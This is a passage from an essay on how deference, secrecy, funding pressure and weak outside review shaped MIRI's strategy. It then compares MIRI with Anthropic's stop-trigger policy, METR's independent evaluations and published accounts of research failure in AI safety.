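The evidence that funding determined MIRI's direction is weak. The best of it comes from around 2012, when Muehlhauser openly acknowledged that supporters were impatient for research. There is better evidence that funding determined how large a project became and how long MIRI could wait before choosing the next one. MIRI also tries to limit its donors' influence. During its latest fundraiser, MIRI (2025) explained that it doesn't publish full lists of its outputs and spending, and that it wants donors who will let it try many odd things without a detailed case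 for each. This protects its plans from donors' tastes, but it also removes one of the few occasions when MIRI would have to justify those plans to anyone else.

### Deference and the neglect of human intelligence amplification

It makes sense to defer to someone who knows more. The trouble starts when people forget that they are deferring, because the same opinion then gets counted many times. Suppose that ten people think a plan is hopeless, and that each opinion, if its owner reached it independently, should double the odds that the plan really is hopeless. Together they should multiply the odds by

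2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If nine of the ten took their opinion from the tenth, the right multiplier is 2. An outsider who hears only the ten opinions can't tell whether this happened.

The best-documented example concerns a plan that few people pursued. Human intelligence amplification was already an old idea when Wei Dai proposed it as an alternative to building a Friendly AI. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had described it in 1993 as one possible route to the Singularity. In 2009 Carl Shulman wrote about iterated embryo selection, which would select embryos over several generations in a laboratory. Around 2011 Justin Shovelain wrote up the case for doing amplification first. Muehlhauser replied, and the discussion then seems to have stopped.

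In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai said he had dropped the subject because he thought others were better placed to pursue it and Shovelain's efforts seemed to be gaining momentum. He did not know what happened next. He suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about building a Friendly AI had discouraged people who deferred to him on strategy, but said he had no direct evidence.

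Another participant offered a simpler explanation. This person had understood Yudkowsky to think that amplification was good and that he was simply working on something else. In recent years they had told several people that amplification needed money and talent, and were asked whether MIRI was already working on it, which it was not. If this was common, people neglected amplification because they assumed MIRI was working on it, without ever deciding that it was a bad idea. The evidence is one person's memory of a few conversations, but it is better than a guess about Yudkowsky's influence.

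Another comment shows how someone can absorb a strategy without its reasons. The writer entered the field after reading the Sequences around 2011. They remembered believing that nobody could stop AI research, so the job was to prepare the theory for a minimal AGI that would shut the research down. Looking back, they saw serious flaws in this and did not know why they had believed it.

There are good rival explanations. One commenter pointed out that selecting embryos for intelligence sounds like eugenics, horrifies people's grandmothers and brings no quick benefit to whoever pays for it. Another explanation is that people expected AGI to arrive too soon for such methods to help. *FAQ*, an essay defending reprogenetics (using reproductive technology to choose or change a child's genes), concedes that the method is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. But it argues that nobody should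 be so sure about the date, and that this reasoning has left amplification badly short of money and people.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), someone who works on human intelligence amplification admits to having always taken for granted that more intelligence was good for humanity. The writer began to examine this belief only after several people asked whether smarter humans would build dangerous AI sooner.

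Distaste and short deadlines could explain most of the neglect without any deference. They don't explain why people thought MIRI was doing the work, or why so few of them debated the question thoroughly. Amplification has since attracted some organized funding, including a grant round described in *SFF's HSEE grant round*.

### Deference in the wider field

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the field forms and passes on its beliefs by looking at its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They describe an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, chooses a career based on the community's discussions, takes a job building language models and reads safety research on the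 same community's forums. The student's agreement should not count for much as a separate opinion, because all those sources are connected, though the student may be right about AI at every step.

The study describes where beliefs come from, which does not settle whether they are true. Hinton and Bengio came to worry about AI after careers spent largely outside this community, so its social habits can't fully explain why people believe in the danger. Ahmed is also a critic of the field. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimates that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety, and worries that readers will mistake their views for a consensus.

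People inside the field have made similar complaints. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them to give their own views without deferring to anyone. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* collects their criticisms. Four thought many people in AI safety don't think enough for themselves, and three thought the movement had long underestimated what it could achieve through the public and policy.

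One reader blamed this second mistake largely on Yudkowsky, but also suggested that it might not have been a mistake, because the early members were so bad at politics that they would probably have failed or done harm. Another pointed out that the interviews don't show whether the other experts agreed with any given complaint. Four people out of 17 is enough to take the problem seriously, but a poor measure of how common it is.

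### Secrecy inside MIRI

Secrecy makes deference harder to avoid, because people can't check work they can't see. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) gives the most detailed account of this from a former MIRI researcher. Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, says MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Besides keeping results from outsiders, researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to admit having a secret project. Instead, they were to describe their own work to an executive, who could put them in touch with anyone doing something similar.

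Under such a rule, only the executives can compare the projects. A researcher who has doubts about one line of work can't find out whether the others are going better. If the executives are wrong about the strategy, the people best able to notice the mistake lack most of the evidence.

Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when people would develop advanced AI. People discouraged her, saying that serious discussion among rationalists would make AI arrive sooner. The expectation of earlier AGI was MIRI's main new reason for changing its strategy in 2017. She recalls someone at a conference early that year joking about a "short timelines bug" going around, after a prominent researcher had been persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away. So MIRI was relying on an estimate that had spread partly by persuasion, while people discouraged one of its own researchers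 from examining the question in public.

The estimate, which covers 2022 to 2032, may have been good. Recent progress has made it look much more reasonable than most people would have thought at the time. But the staff could not have known it was good without the kind of discussion she proposed.

She also describes pressure to defer. Someone in the community told her that if she thought AGI was probably not coming soon, she must think she was a better judge of such questions than Yudkowsky. She later added, probably correctly, that Yudkowsky himself would reject this way of arguing.

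Taylor wrote her post four years after she left. By her own account, she was unsure during the period it describes whether she or the leadership was being unreasonable. Much of the post and of the longest critical reply is about mental health in the surrounding community, which has little bearing on how MIRI chose its plans. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied that he believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. He thought she had misunderstood some conversations, including what he had said about a plan for a limited AI to design nanotechnology that can upload a human mind to a computer. He said he had meant it as his best concrete idea, without much confidence that it would work, and that when he said "we" needed such a plan, he meant humanity, not MIRI. In his reply, he did not dispute the rule against asking about colleagues' work.

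Her account fits poorly with MIRI's 2019 description of itself as an organization with little hierarchy that respected its researchers' own models of the problem. Both could be partly true, since an organization can let people think freely about their own projects while telling them little about anyone else's. MIRI was also trying to attract donors and recruits when it wrote that description, and Taylor had left two years earlier.

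By the end of 2019, MIRI's supporters had very little evidence for judging its progress. Soares told them that results were coming more slowly than he had expected, but that he felt less confused every week. Even if that was accurate, donors couldn't tell whether he was making useful progress, because someone making none could feel the same way. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, was among the experts who later said that MIRI had been too secretive about its results.

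MIRI recognized the failure despite its secrecy, since it abandoned the project a year later without outside pressure. The secrecy may have delayed that decision, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

Readers of Soares's reply also argued over whether MIRI was a research organization or an advocacy group. One thought it risky to be both, because an advocate wants people to believe that the problem is extremely hard, while a researcher should look for ways to make it easy and may hesitate to suggest one to a boss who has publicly said there is none. Another reader answered that MIRI was obviously not an advocacy group, because it had said almost nothing for four years. Since then MIRI has made advocacy its main work, so the first reader's worry applies much more now than it did in 2021.

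### Triggers written in advance

An organization can guard against some of these pressures by writing down, before it starts a project, what would make it stop. For MIRI's confidential project, a useful trigger might have been "If the new method cannot learn these three tasks by December 2019, we will hire nobody else for it." A trigger that specifies an observation, a date and an action protects leaders from their own attachment to the plan and gives junior staff something to cite besides their own opinion.

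Anthropic's safety policy has a trigger of this kind for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if the company either observes or expects a large enough acceleration. In an amended filing for its share sale on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, and that it based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

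In one way this is how a trigger ought to work, because a company that waits until it can measure a dangerous acceleration may be too late to do anything about it. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they could check a measurement. If Anthropic's managers had been less impressed by their next model, they could have concluded in good faith that they were still below the threshold. Five days before the announcement, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. So Anthropic had an outside measurement of something closely related, but it based its announcement on its own forecast.

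The company also has strong reasons to keep going once it has crossed such a line. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of an earlier version of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. It would slow its most advanced work only if the rest of the industry did the same. So the threshold is a warning about the same thing the business is trying to achieve. If Anthropic had promised in writing to stop at that point, keeping the promise would have meant giving up more with every success.

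A trigger also covers only what the people who write it think of. In 2000, Yudkowsky could have written a sensible trigger about computing costs or the number of programmers, but not about whether a superintelligence would be moral, because he did not yet see that as an open question.

### Outside review

Reviewers can notice what insiders have stopped questioning, but they need access. When GiveWell reviewed the Singularity Institute, it relied only on public documents and conversations, and an organization can easily limit that kind of access.

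In October 2026 Anthropic went much further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organizations that let them publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

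METR's first assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, showed both the value and the limits of this arrangement. METR reached an uncomfortable conclusion about the pace of progress, attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This criticism is evidence that the reviewers were not merely being polite. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR, as MIRI's donors once had to trust Soares. This is still an improvement, because METR does not work for the company it is judging.

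The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour or close it, whereas METR has access because Anthropic allows it. METR was also asked a factual question, how fast the research is accelerating. The reviewers have no say in the strategic question of whether a company that worries about AI should be accelerating it at all.

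Reviewers may also share the assumptions of those they review. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, took part in the conversations that MIRI published in late 2021, along with Christiano, Karnofsky, Tallinn and Cotra. Much of the outside review in this field therefore comes from people who have been talking to each other for years, although this is not a sign of bias and the participants disagreed a great deal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building its own intellectual world, the field escaped some of academia's faults but perhaps also gave up some of academia's strengths. Reviewers from other disciplines would be more independent but would need longer to understand the work.

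### Published accounts of failure

When a group explains why something failed, others can avoid repeating it or try again differently. A good account describes what the group attempted and how it knew the attempt wasn't working. MIRI's 2020 announcement was honest about the failure but left out almost everything another team could use.

Lindsey's December 2026 post is more useful. It explains why Anthropic's interpretability team no longer aims to explain neural networks completely. The team will now concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Much of its earlier research is public, so outsiders can examine the methods and judge whether the team is giving up too early. The 18-month timeline also lets them check by the summer of 2028 what the new work has achieved.

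The account still comes from people who have already chosen the new direction, and an organization explaining such a choice tends to present the old work as hard and the new work as promising. Few will write that they managed a project badly, although Soares did list that as a possibility. Someone who has left can be franker, as Taylor was about the machine-learning agenda, but may worry about how a former employer will respond. Soares acknowledged this problem at the start of his reply to her, saying he was reluctant to answer in case other people concluded that they could not criticize MIRI without its director arguing with them.

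*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials publicly, document their claims so that outsiders can verify them, and disclose the results of attempts to find flaws. The code is meant to reduce the field's reliance on trust and reputation. It would work well for most research, but it would help little in the cases where secrecy did most to protect a strategy from criticism. MIRI and Anthropic both held material back because of what other developers might do with it. Anyone who accepts that reason will want an exception to the code, and the people who decide what the exception covers will usually be those with an interest in withholding the material.

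### Recorded dissent and forecasts

MIRI printed a staff member's dissent alongside its strategy in 2024, which few organizations do. Publishing a dissent lets people check later who was right, and shows outsiders that the staff are not unanimous. But an organization can still ignore a public objection. Wei Dai's objections to the plan to build a Friendly AI were public from 2004, and he later noticed that Yudkowsky had never replied to many of his posts. Someone in charge has to be responsible for answering objections, and preferably for saying what evidence would show that the dissenter is right.

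The people most likely to disagree may also have left, or never joined. Taylor thought she probably would not have got the job at MIRI if she had been someone who trusted her own judgment over an organization's. She was a bitter former employee, but any group that recruits from its own readers, as MIRI did through LessWrong, should expect less disagreement than it would get from equally able people chosen at random.

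Forecasts are easier to check than arguments, and a dated series of them can expose a mistake before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI within ten years, and expects next year's news to move that estimate to either 60% or 20%. If the two are equally likely, the average is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%,

which matches the present estimate, as it should. If the person instead expects the estimate to rise on average, it is too low now and they should raise it today. Taylor remembers a colleague in 2017 who noticed that his predicted date for AGI kept moving in the same direction, and who decided to make the whole change at once. A written record makes this sort of drift visible. It can't tell anyone whether the cause is a run of real surprises or a slow surrender to the opinion of the people at lunch, and for that the organization would have to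 collect the forecasts privately, before its members had talked to each other.

Forecasts about an organization's own conduct are rarer. In the 2025 discussion of MIRI's early plans, Habryka judged that a prediction Shulman had made 14 years earlier matched what happened next, when MIRI tried to solve the problem directly, saw that this was failing and changed course. Shulman knew the organization well and was willing to put his view of it in writing.

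Most statements about MIRI's prospects were too vague to test in this way. In December 2019, for example, Soares expected exciting results on the core problems "reasonably soon". If he had given a probability and a date, his staff and donors could have compared them with the outcome twelve months later.
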